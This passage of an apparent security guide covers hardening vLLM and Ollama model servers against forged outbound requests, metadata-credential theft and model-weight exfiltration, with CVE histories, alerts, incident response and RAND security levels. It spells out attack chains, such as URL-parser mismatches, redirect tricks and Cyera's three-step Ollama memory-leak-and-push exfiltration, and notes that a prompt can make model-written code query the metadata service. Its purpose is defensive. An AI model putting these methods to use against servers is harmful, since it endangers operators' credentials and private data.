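| March 2026 | CVE-2026-25960 | A second downloader also disagreed with the checker | 0.17.0 |
| April 2026 | CVE-2026-34753 | Batch jobs ignored the list | 0.19.0 |
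| August 2026 | CVE-2026-73560 | One model's own loader ignored the list | 0.26.0 |

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2011* describes the original flaw. vLLM restricted which local files a caller could open but not which network hosts a caller could make the server contact. The entry is dated July 2026, but CIRCL's *ghsa-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* shows that the advisory first appeared on 7 October 2025.

The remedy was the `--allowed-media-domains` option, which the owner would set for gpu-07 to a single entry, the photo store's hostname. Upgrading vLLM without setting this option doesn't protect the server, because the check runs only if the list has entries, according to code in OSV's *GHSA-pf3h-qjgv-vcpr* (2026). An inventory that records only the vLLM version therefore can't show whether a server is protected, so the start-up options field should include this list.

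The same code compares only hostnames and requires an exact match. A subdomain therefore needs its own entry, and requests can go to any port on a permitted host unless a firewall restricts them.

**Redirects.** A web server can answer a request by redirecting the client to another address. If a permitted site redirects visitors to addresses they supply, a caller can give vLLM a URL on that site that passes the check and then redirects vLLM to an internal machine. vLLM's developers suggest setting `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0` to prevent this. Some legitimate downloads then fail. For example, GitHub redirects some file downloads to a different hostname, which the operator would have to add to the list.

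**Inconsistent URL parsing.** To check a hostname, a program must first split the web address into parts such as the user name, host and path. Two published standards for doing this treat backslashes differently. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026) explains that vLLM used one Python library to check the host and another to download the file. A caller could write an address in which the checker found a permitted host and the downloader found a different one.

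The developers then switched the checker to the library that the downloader used. But vLLM has a second download function, for handling many requests at once, that uses a different library. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) describes how that function still didn't match the checker, so the same kind of trick worked there. OSV's records differ on whether the first repair arrived in 0.14.1 or in 0.15.1, the version given in OSV's *CVE-2026-25960* (2026). Operators need at least 0.17.0 for the second repair, so they can ignore the difference.

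An egress proxy such as Smokescreen avoids this problem because the program that checks the hostname also opens the connection.

vLLM's batch runner reads a file with one request per line, and a request to transcribe audio can include the recording's address. Version 0.16.0 added a function for downloading these recordings that ignored the domain list, so anyone who could supply a line of the file could choose where the runner sent its download request. The list now covers batch jobs too.

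The August flaw was similar but more serious. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026), the code for one model family, MiMo-V2-Omni, loaded images and audio with its own functions. These functions applied neither the domain list nor the limit on local files, so a caller could make the server open any file that the vLLM process could read. Opening a local file needs no network connection, so an egress rule can't stop it. Running vLLM under an account that can read only its own files limits which files a caller can reach.

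The inventory shows gpu-07 running version 0.26.0, the first with all five fixes. A later release could add another loader that ignores the list, so the owner should test the list after every upgrade. The owner can ask the server to fetch a harmless image from a test host that isn't on the list and check that the host receives no request. The firewall must allow traffic to that host during the test, or it will block the request even if the server ignores the list.

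### A domain list compared with a network rule

The original vLLM advisory argues against leaving the problem to llm-d, a system that runs vLLM across a Kubernetes cluster, because such an orchestrator can't easily distinguish vLLM's own requests from those a caller has forged. Both come from the same pod. OSV gives the example of a caller who makes vLLM contact an internal management service and report false figures for cache use. This might lead llm-d to add or remove servers for no reason.

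That argument is correct for destinations the server needs. The firewall lets gpu-07 connect to the model store on port 443 because the server downloads weights from there, and it can't distinguish a connection for weights from one for a file that a caller claims is a photograph. The domain list can make that distinction because it applies only to media.

The argument doesn't replace a network rule, though. While the checker and the downloader were inconsistent with each other, a caller could have used a server with no egress rules to reach any internal machine. On gpu-07, the same caller could have reached only the few destinations on the network allowlist and services on the machine itself. A network rule also covers malicious code in a model file, which vLLM's domain list doesn't restrict. An operator should use both, but if there is time for only one today, the network rule covers more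 kinds of attack.

A better long-term solution is to stop the model server from fetching media at all. The chatbot's software can download the photograph, check its size and type, and include it in the request as encoded text, which most servers accept. The encoding makes a 6 MB photograph about 8 MB. The gateway then rejects any request that contains a web address, and gpu-07 no longer needs access to the photo store. Any attempt by the model server to fetch media is then suspicious.

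The program that downloads the photographs still needs the same protection, but it can run on a small machine with no model weights, GPU or cloud role, where a forged request is less useful to an attacker.

Neither kind of list controls which photographs a caller may see. If the photo store accepts every request from gpu-07, an employee could enter the address of a customer's photograph they aren't allowed to open, and the chatbot would describe it. The chatbot's software should first check the employee's permission, then issue a link that opens only that photograph and expires after a few minutes.

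### Protecting the metadata service

In the older version of AWS's metadata service, IMDSv1, a program gets the machine's credentials with ordinary GET requests. An image loader sends the same kind of request.

With IMDSv2, a program must first send a PUT request to get a session token, then include the token in a header of every GET request, according to AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works*. An image loader that can only send plain GET requests can't obtain the token or add the header. A session lasts up to six hours, and AWS accepts its token only from the machine where the session began.

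This token opens only the metadata service and doesn't tie the cloud credentials themselves to the machine.

IMDSv2 protects a machine only if the operator makes the token mandatory, because requests without one otherwise still work. Some old software may depend on those requests, so the operator should first check the MetadataNoToken metric, which counts them. Once the count stays at zero, the operator can require tokens on existing machines and make that the account's default for new ones, as AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2* describes. The metadata services of Google Cloud and Azure require a special header on each request, which gives similar protection against a simple image loader.

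A second setting, the hop limit, restricts how far the reply containing the token can travel. Each router or similar device the reply passes through uses up one hop. A container on Docker's default network is one hop further away than a program running directly on the machine, so with a limit of 1, the reply reaches the machine but not the container.

Sysdig recommends a hop limit of 1, but AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* warns that this can prevent software in containers from getting a response and suggests 2 as one remedy. Machines that start from Amazon Linux 2023 require IMDSv2 but default to a limit of 2, according to AWS's *IMDSv2*.

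A hop limit of 1 is better than 2 if the containers don't need the machine's cloud role. If they do, the operator should give each workload its own narrow role through the cluster's identity system, and can then often lower the limit to 1. The limit hardly matters for a plain image-fetching flaw, because the loader can't request a token at either setting. It matters when an attacker can run code in a container, since that code can send the PUT request for a token.

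Several gaps remain even with mandatory tokens and a limit of 1:

- Code that runs directly on the machine, or in a container on the host network, can still get a token.
- A flaw that lets the caller choose the request's method and headers can get one too.
- The metadata service can also have an IPv6 address, fd00:ec2::254, so a firewall rule for 169.254.169.254 alone is incomplete.
- Amazon's container service, ECS, has a separate metadata address, 169.254.170.2, which these settings don't cover.
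- Other internal services don't ask for the token, so a forged request can still reach them.

Giving a server a narrow role limits the damage if its credentials are stolen. The role on gpu-07 can only read one storage bucket, so a thief could read the photographs there but couldn't start new GPU machines.

### Ollama and the registry a caller names

Callers can make an Ollama server open outbound connections without sending it any media. A request to download ("pull") or upload ("push") a model includes the model's name, which can include the host to contact, so a caller can make the server connect to their own host.

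This weakness in downloads is tracked as CVE-2026-5530. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* states that it affects Ollama up to 0.18.1 and had no patch at the time of writing. Zenity's decoys received a few dozen download requests of this kind from three addresses between 24 March and 11 April 2026, and attackers also tried the upload route. Each request named a callback service, so the sender would learn whether the server could make outbound connections.

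GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports an earlier, much larger campaign that used 62 addresses in 27 countries and included 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas 2025. GreyNoise's analysts think the senders were probably security researchers or people seeking rewards for finding bugs. Zenity's researchers suspect the senders they saw had worse intentions, because other security companies had flagged the addresses as malicious and one belonged to the Tor anonymity network. That is weak evidence of intent, since many people share a Tor address. Both companies saw only tests on decoys, but Rapid7 found 1,817 servers with models named after bare addresses, which suggests that some real servers did connect.

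The same feature was essential to CVE-2026-7482, the memory leak mentioned earlier. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes three steps, none of which needs a login:

1. The attacker uploads a model file that claims to contain much more data than it does.
2. The attacker asks Ollama to create a model from it. Ollama reads past the end of the file's data and copies whatever is next in memory into the new model.
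3. The attacker tells Ollama to push the new model to a server the attacker controls.

In Cyera's demonstration, the copied memory contained other users' prompts, system prompts and environment variables. The researchers write that the leak would be "pretty useless" without a way to get the data back, and the only way they describe is pushing the model. The attack would have failed at the third step on a server that could connect only to an internal model store. An allowlist that includes a public registry offers less certain protection, because a rule that permits downloads from a host may also permit uploads to it.

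Cyera's researchers overstate the exposure. They write that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, but the official record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) contradicts this. Their figure of 300,000 exposed servers is also higher than any of the scan totals given earlier.

The history of this flaw is a good reason to set egress rules before anyone announces a problem. Cyera reported it on 2 February 2026, and Ollama's developers shared a proposed fix on 25 February. The flaw didn't get a CVE number until 28 April, and the record became public in early May. A team that upgraded only in response to security notices would not have known about the flaw for over two months after the fix existed, but an egress rule would have blocked the push throughout that time.

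HOL's *CVE-2026-85180 lets Ollama model pulls reach internal hosts* describes a later flaw that also involved redirects, in which a registry could redirect a model download to an internal machine. Ollama 0.34.2 checks where redirects lead. Permitting only a trusted registry's name reduces the risk, but HOL still recommends blocking internal destinations at the network level.

GreyNoise and Zenity both advise operators to configure Ollama to accept models only from trusted registries, but neither names a setting that does this. Instead, the gateway should refuse requests to `/api/pull`, `/api/push`, `/api/create` and `/api/blobs` from everyone except administrators, and the firewall should allow outbound connections only to the internal store.

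### Code that the model writes

vLLM's optional Python tool gives callers a more powerful way to make connections, because model-written code can send any kind of request. The operator turns it on with `--tool-server demo`, which also enables a web search tool that sends queries to an outside company, Exa.

The code runs in a container that inherits Docker's network settings from the host. On Docker's default network, the code can usually reach the internet and the internal network. On the host network, it uses the machine's own address, so a firewall outside the machine can't distinguish its traffic from the model server's. The code may also be able to reach the unencrypted ports that vLLM opens for communication between its processes.

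Mandatory session tokens don't protect the metadata service from this code, which can send the PUT request to get a token. A hop limit of 1 helps on the default network but not on the host network. A prompt that asks the model to "check the server's configuration" might be enough to trigger a request to the metadata service.

An operator who doesn't need the Python tool should leave it off. To keep web search without Python, the operator can leave `code_interpreter` out of `VLLM_GPT_OSS_SYSTEM_TOOL_MCP_LABELS`, the setting that controls which built-in tools callers may request through MCP. For production, vLLM's developers suggest building a separate sandbox with stricter isolation.

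The simplest such sandbox has no network. Docker can start a container this way, and calculations, charts and text processing still work if the image already includes the necessary Python packages. The application can copy input files in and results out. If the code needs an internal service, the code should run on a separate machine with its own short allowlist and no cloud role.

A separate machine also helps if an attacker takes over the model server process. The server needs access to Docker to start containers, and on a standard installation that access amounts to administrator rights over the host, so the attacker could switch off the host firewall.

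### Alerts worth setting

Sysdig's researchers recommend monitoring connections from model servers to loopback, link-local and private addresses, and write that there should be none in normal operation. On gpu-07, an alert on these connections would go off with every photograph, because all the server's legitimate destinations have private addresses. It would be better to alert on any destination outside the server's allowlist, but this requires an accurate permitted-egress field in the inventory.

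| Alert | Where to look | How to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| A connection to a destination outside the allowlist | Firewall or network policy log | If the firewall blocked it, investigate the same day; if it succeeded, investigate now |
| An unexpected process contacts the metadata service | Monitoring software on the host | Investigate now |
| A metadata request without a session token | Cloud metrics | Old software or a forged request |
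| A lookup of a callback service's name | DNS log | Somebody is probably testing the server |
| A model name that contains an outside host | Gateway log | Should be rare if models come from an internal store |
| One caller's media requests fail for several hosts or ports within a minute | Gateway and model server logs | Probably a port scan through the server |

Sysdig offers ready-made rules for Falco, a monitoring tool, that report any container contacting the metadata service on AWS, Google Cloud or Azure. A server that gets its storage credentials from that service will trigger the rules, so the operator needs an exception for the server's process. Forged requests come from the same process, so the exception makes the rules less useful for detecting them. The exception is unnecessary if the server gets its storage access some other way.

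Once tokens are mandatory, AWS counts refused requests in a separate metric, MetadataNoTokenRejected. An increase is a useful warning because it can reveal a failed attempt.

Lists of known callback services are worth loading into the DNS filter, but they are always incomplete. GreyNoise's analysts saw 580 callback domains and recommend blocking seven broad patterns that cover them. None of the seven matches requestrepo.com, the service that the LMDeploy attacker used. A resolver that answers only for approved names would have refused requests for requestrepo.com as well as the 580 domains.

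Network logs list the model server as the source of every fetch, whichever caller requested it, so the gateway should record the caller, the time and any media URL for each request. The program that fetches media should record the IP address it contacted. Some URLs contain temporary passwords, so the logging software should remove everything after the question mark in each URL.

### The first response

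Suppose the DNS log shows at 14:10 that gpu-07 looked up a callback service. The on-call engineer can work through these steps:

1. Remove gpu-07 from the gateway and block its outbound traffic with a stateless rule, which also cuts existing connections. Leave the machine switched on so that the contents of its memory survive.
2. Copy the gateway, DNS, firewall and model server logs. On an Ollama server, save the model list too, since it may contain the attacker's address.
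3. Cancel every credential that the server could read, including its cloud role's current sessions and any keys in its environment variables.
4. Find the caller in the gateway log, list every address they asked the server to fetch and check which connections succeeded.
5. Search the cloud account's audit log for use of the server's role from unfamiliar addresses.
6. Install the repaired software, repeat the egress tests and return the server to service.

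The third step comes before the investigation because a thief can use stolen credentials within minutes, and patching the server doesn't cancel them. On AWS, an administrator can revoke a role's active sessions, which blocks all credentials issued before that moment. This also interrupts the legitimate server until it gets new credentials.

The search in the fifth step should go back to the first day callers could reach the server while it ran the flawed version, because attacks may have begun before the first alert. Sysdig recommends replacing the role credentials of every publicly reachable LMDeploy server that ran version 0.12.2 or earlier, even if no one has seen an attack. Cyera gives similar advice about the secrets on exposed Ollama servers.

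If the logs show only forged fetches, the attacker probably never ran code on gpu-07, and the team may not need to rebuild it. The team should instead check the internal services that the server contacted. If an unfamiliar program ran, or the server's Python tool was on, the team should rebuild the machine from an approved image before giving it new keys. A lookup of a callback service with no later activity may be only a test, but in the RAGFlow case attackers ran code on the server several days after such a test, so the team should watch the server closely for at least two weeks after it returns to service.

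## Limiting how much data can leave, to protect model weights

An allowlist limits where a model server can connect, but not how much data it sends. It also doesn't cover replies, which leave on connections that callers opened. An intruder on the server could copy data to a permitted destination or hide it in ordinary-looking replies. A volume limit applies to all data leaving the server, whoever opened the connection, and triggers an alert or stops the traffic when the total gets too high.

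Counting bytes can reveal the theft of model weights because weights are much larger than text. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 GB, about as much as 47 million pages of plain English.

### What a volume limit can protect

Some weights are private because the organisation trained the model itself or received it under a confidential licence. Copying these weights is enough to harm the organisation. A thief has no reason to steal a model from a server if anyone can download it from Hugging Face.

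An organisation that runs a public model has less to lose from theft of the weights than from theft of its prompts, credentials and private fine-tuning (extra training on its own examples), which are too small for a volume limit to protect. A team can store its fine-tuning as an adapter, a file (often around 100 MB) of changes to the public model. At 200 kB a second, an adapter of that size leaves in about 8 minutes, a thousand 2 kB prompts in 10 seconds, and an API key almost instantly.

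Data can also leak without any extra traffic: if one caller's data reaches another in an ordinary reply, the byte count looks normal. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) describes how a configuration mismatch triggered a bug in SGLang that exposed parts of the KV cache (the server's stored intermediate results) across requests.

Research know-how can involve even less data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the US research organisation RAND, notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some AI techniques.

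An organisation with only public models should therefore spend its time on destination rules and access control. A simple alert on outbound volume is still worthwhile because it may reveal someone copying a whole store of photographs.

### How long copying takes

The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the connection's speed. A 140 GB model (1,120 gigabits) takes about 19 minutes to copy at 1 Gbit/s and about 31 hours at 10 Mbit/s.

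Now suppose a busy service sends 1,000 replies at once, each at 50 tokens a second, and a token averages 4 bytes of text. The service sends 200 kB a second, so its total output matches the size of the model in about 8 days. Even if outbound traffic were capped at this normal rate, a thief who could use all of the service's output could take the whole model in that time. A thief who had to hide the data among real replies would need longer.

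Compression and model size change these times considerably:

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 200 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters at 16 bits | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours | 8 days |
| The same model at 4 bits | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 2 days |
| The same model, compressed 16-fold | 8.75 GB | 70 seconds | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| 405 billion parameters at 16 bits | 810 GB | 1.8 hours | 7.5 days | 47 days |

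The 16-fold figure comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), in which Brown, Rivera and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model that much with little loss of quality. When they compressed a 7-billion-parameter model only about tenfold, it lost much of its accuracy, though they also retrained it far less afterwards. Sixteen-fold is therefore a cautious planning assumption for a 70-billion-parameter model, not an established result.

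*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) advises operators to allow for such methods by treating the weights as no more than a tenth of their size in memory. The 140 GB model then counts as 14 GB. Small models are harder to protect by limiting outbound data. The 8-billion-parameter model on gpu-07 is 16 GB at 16 bits, so it would count as only 1.6 GB.

An intruder may also be able to send data out by several routes at once. Suppose 70 servers each hold a copy of the 140 GB model, and each is limited to sending 200 kB a second. Together they can send 14 MB a second, so an intruder who controlled them all could take a different part of the model from each and have the whole model in under three hours.

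Limits on user accounts have the same weakness. RAND gives 100 tokens a second as a possible limit for one set of credentials. At 4 bytes a token, one account would take about 11 years to receive 140 GB, but 1,000 accounts would take 4 days. Operators therefore also need to limit the total, and RAND recommends looking for unusual volume across all users.

The 4 bytes a token covers only the text. When a server streams a reply in OpenAI's format, it typically wraps each token in a message of a few hundred bytes that repeats the model's name and other details. At 250 bytes a token, the busy service sends 12.5 MB a second, and its total output reaches the model's size in about three hours instead of 8 days. A small relay program beside the model servers can remove the wrapping before the data crosses the limited connection, and the gateway can restore it on the other side.

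Images and sound use far more of an outbound data limit than text. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average text user receives about 30 kB a day, and that one generated image a day raises this to about 1.5 MB. They suggest separating the language model's servers from the systems that send the finished media to users. The limit protecting the weights then only has to allow for the language model's own output.

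*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that compressing replies lets operators set tighter limits without harming users, because text is generally easier to compress than weights. If replies shrink to a quarter of their size and the limit is lowered to match, stealing the weights from the busy service takes 32 days instead of 8. The advantage may be smaller than the paper suggests, though, because a thief can compress the weights further by accepting some damage to them, as Brown and colleagues' experiments show.

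### Where to put the limit

For most organisations, the best place to limit outbound data is the firewall or switch at the edge of the model servers' own network, provided that every route out passes through it. A gateway can limit how many tokens each caller receives, but it can't count traffic that bypasses it. A host firewall can count all of the server's traffic, but an intruder may switch it off.

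Many firewalls can limit speed but not a daily total. The team can calculate the total from flow logs and have a script block traffic when the total reaches the limit. Those logs may arrive ten minutes late, and a 1 Gbit/s connection can carry 75 GB in that time, so the daily limit works best combined with a speed limit. At 10 Mbit/s, no more than 750 MB can leave before the script reacts.

A physically slow connection is harder to tamper with because no software setting can make it faster. But 10 Mbit/s still allows 108 GB a day to leave, so all but very slow connections also need a daily limit.

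Limiting how much data can leave the data centre doesn't protect a copy of the weights on a laptop. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines. A team should find and remove such copies before it spends money on limiting the data centre's outbound traffic.

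### Setting the limit and deciding what happens when traffic reaches it

Suppose an organisation runs a private 70-billion-parameter model for its staff. On average, 20 replies stream at once. After a relay removes the wrapping, they total 4 kB a second, or about 350 MB a day. The team records outbound traffic for a month and finds that the busiest day's total was 400 MB. It sets an alert at 400 MB and a daily limit of 500 MB.

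A thief using the entire 500 MB every day would need 280 days to copy 140 GB, but only 28 days to copy the 14 GB that RAND's rule assumes. If the team isn't confident of finding an intruder well within 28 days, it needs a lower limit or better monitoring. The daily alert may not help, because a patient thief can stay below 400 MB a day. Running totals for the month and the year make a small daily excess easier to see.

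When the alert goes off, the on-call engineer can compare the number of bytes that left the network with the size of the text the model generated. If callers received 380 MB of replies but 450 MB left, something else sent the other 70 MB. A rise that matches the replies may mean that more people are using the assistant, but the engineer should still check whether one account received an unusually large share of them.

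When outbound traffic reaches the limit, the firewall can block it or slow it down. Blocking is the most reliable way to prevent further loss, but staff lose the assistant until someone investigates. It also lets a malicious user shut down the service by requesting thousands of long replies, though quotas for individual callers make this harder. Slowing traffic to its normal average keeps the service running and still limits how much data can leave, so it is a reasonable choice for a tool people depend on. In either case, raising the limit should require two people, neither of them using an account that administers the model servers.

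NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, calls for tests of whether data can get out. To test a volume limit, the team can create a large file of random data on a model server and send it to a test machine outside. The data should be random because a network device might compress an ordinary file, which would distort the count. The team should send data over two routes at once to check that the limit applies to their total, and continue the test after a firewall restart in case the restart resets the counter.

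### Backups and new servers

Starting three new model servers may require copying 140 GB three times, which would set off any useful alert. The simplest solution is to keep the internal model store inside the same limited network as the servers. New servers can then load weights at full speed, and only replies, logs and similar small traffic cross the boundary. Downloads from the staging machine don't set off the alert either, because the weights travel inwards.

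A nightly backup of a whole model server could send the weights to another building every night, and an intruder could disguise a theft as one of those backups. Server backups should leave out the weights, since the model store already has them, along with their hashes. The store needs its own backup in a second location, updated only when the model changes.

For that copy, the team can create a temporary exception that permits 150 GB to one address on one night. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each full copy of valuable weights. They should also set the number of copies in advance, and someone should record each one. The team can also move the weights on an encrypted disk, which avoids raising the network limit.

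A permanent exception for "backup traffic" would defeat the purpose, because the weights are exactly what such an exception would let through.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report set out five security levels, which AI developers and security researchers have since used as a common scale. Each level describes the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers | Limit on output |
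|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | None, but weights stay on servers and the organisation tracks copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | For example, under 1% of the weights' size a year for people who run their own code on the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A hardware limit on all connections together, for example 5% a year |
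| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use |

The SL3 limit of 1% a year is one of three options. An organisation can instead give users a reviewed interface that returns only the model's output, or a room with an isolated network. A public chatbot with a reviewed interface can therefore meet SL3 without staying under the limit.

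Operators should check the totals before copying RAND's SL3 examples. RAND suggests limiting a server to 400 KB an hour, which is about 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35% of a 1 TB model. But it also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB a month, with at most 50 accounts. If all 50 researchers used their full quota, 600 GB would leave in a year, or 60% of the same model.

The SL4 limit also covers replies to users, which makes it very strict. For a 140 GB model, 5% a year is 7 GB, or about 220 bytes a second. The busy service described earlier sends 200,000 bytes a second, so its weights would have to be about 126 TB for a year of replies to fit within 5%.

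RAND reports a "heated debate" about such limits among the experts it interviewed. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal use, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users. Either view can be right, depending on the system. A huge model that answers a few hundred researchers can have a tight limit, but a small model with a million users can't. RAND acknowledges that the 5% threshold needs more research, and that the whole approach may fail if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

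### What AI developers have disclosed

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its model weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. The company expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet that low in May 2025. It also wrote that it might eventually have to move its weights to networks with no outside connection.

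According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the announcement that accompanied the report, setting limits also forced the company to work out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. A smaller organisation can expect the same benefit, even if its first limit is too loose to stop a theft.

Anthropic's 2025 report gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't repeat the calculations above for its models. ASL-3 also leaves some of the most capable attackers out of scope, such as insiders with access to systems that process the weights, and state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company.

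The report lists several security certifications, mentions regular penetration tests, and says that outside auditors reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. This is good evidence that outsiders have examined the company's security programme, but the report doesn't give the result of any independent test of the bandwidth limit.

Later documents have added more oversight than technical detail. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, to request an external review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says its public version omits some material, partly to avoid telling attackers about current protections. That is a fair reason to withhold the exact limit on outbound data, but the company could still let an independent tester try to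 exceed it and publish whether the attempt succeeded.

Comparing developers is difficult. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk had to estimate AI laboratories' security levels because the laboratories hadn't published them. In a separate report on how governments might regulate AI security, RAND notes that companies' commitments are voluntary and their approaches inconsistent. A customer who depends on a developer to protect private weights should ask where the limit on outbound data applies, whether it covers the total across all exits, and who last tested it.

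### Work on the highest level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026 by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for SL5. They lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft credits security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI as contributors, but says they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

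The draft places weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave. This limit is meant to hold even if an intruder has defeated every other protection without being noticed. Data too large to send at that speed has to leave on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

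Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the output before it reaches the boundary. For example, a program inside the enclave can remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its replies or combine many results into a summary. A smaller organisation can do the same without losing much, because a model that reasons at length may generate thousands of tokens that the user never needs to see.

The draft lists the size of the limit as an open question. It also warns that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and calls for other controls if they aren't.

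In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) states that organisations can now build SL5 facilities for running trained models with proven technology, including data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. These facilities have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototypes, so the claim still has to be tested on a working data centre.

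Other methods aim to make a stolen copy less useful. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system from the company OPAQUE that ties weights to approved machines. OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, so it doesn't yet show that the lock works in practice. Brown and colleagues tested hidden marks in the weights that let an owner identify a stolen copy and trace where and when it was stolen. The marks survived further training, but the researchers didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove them.
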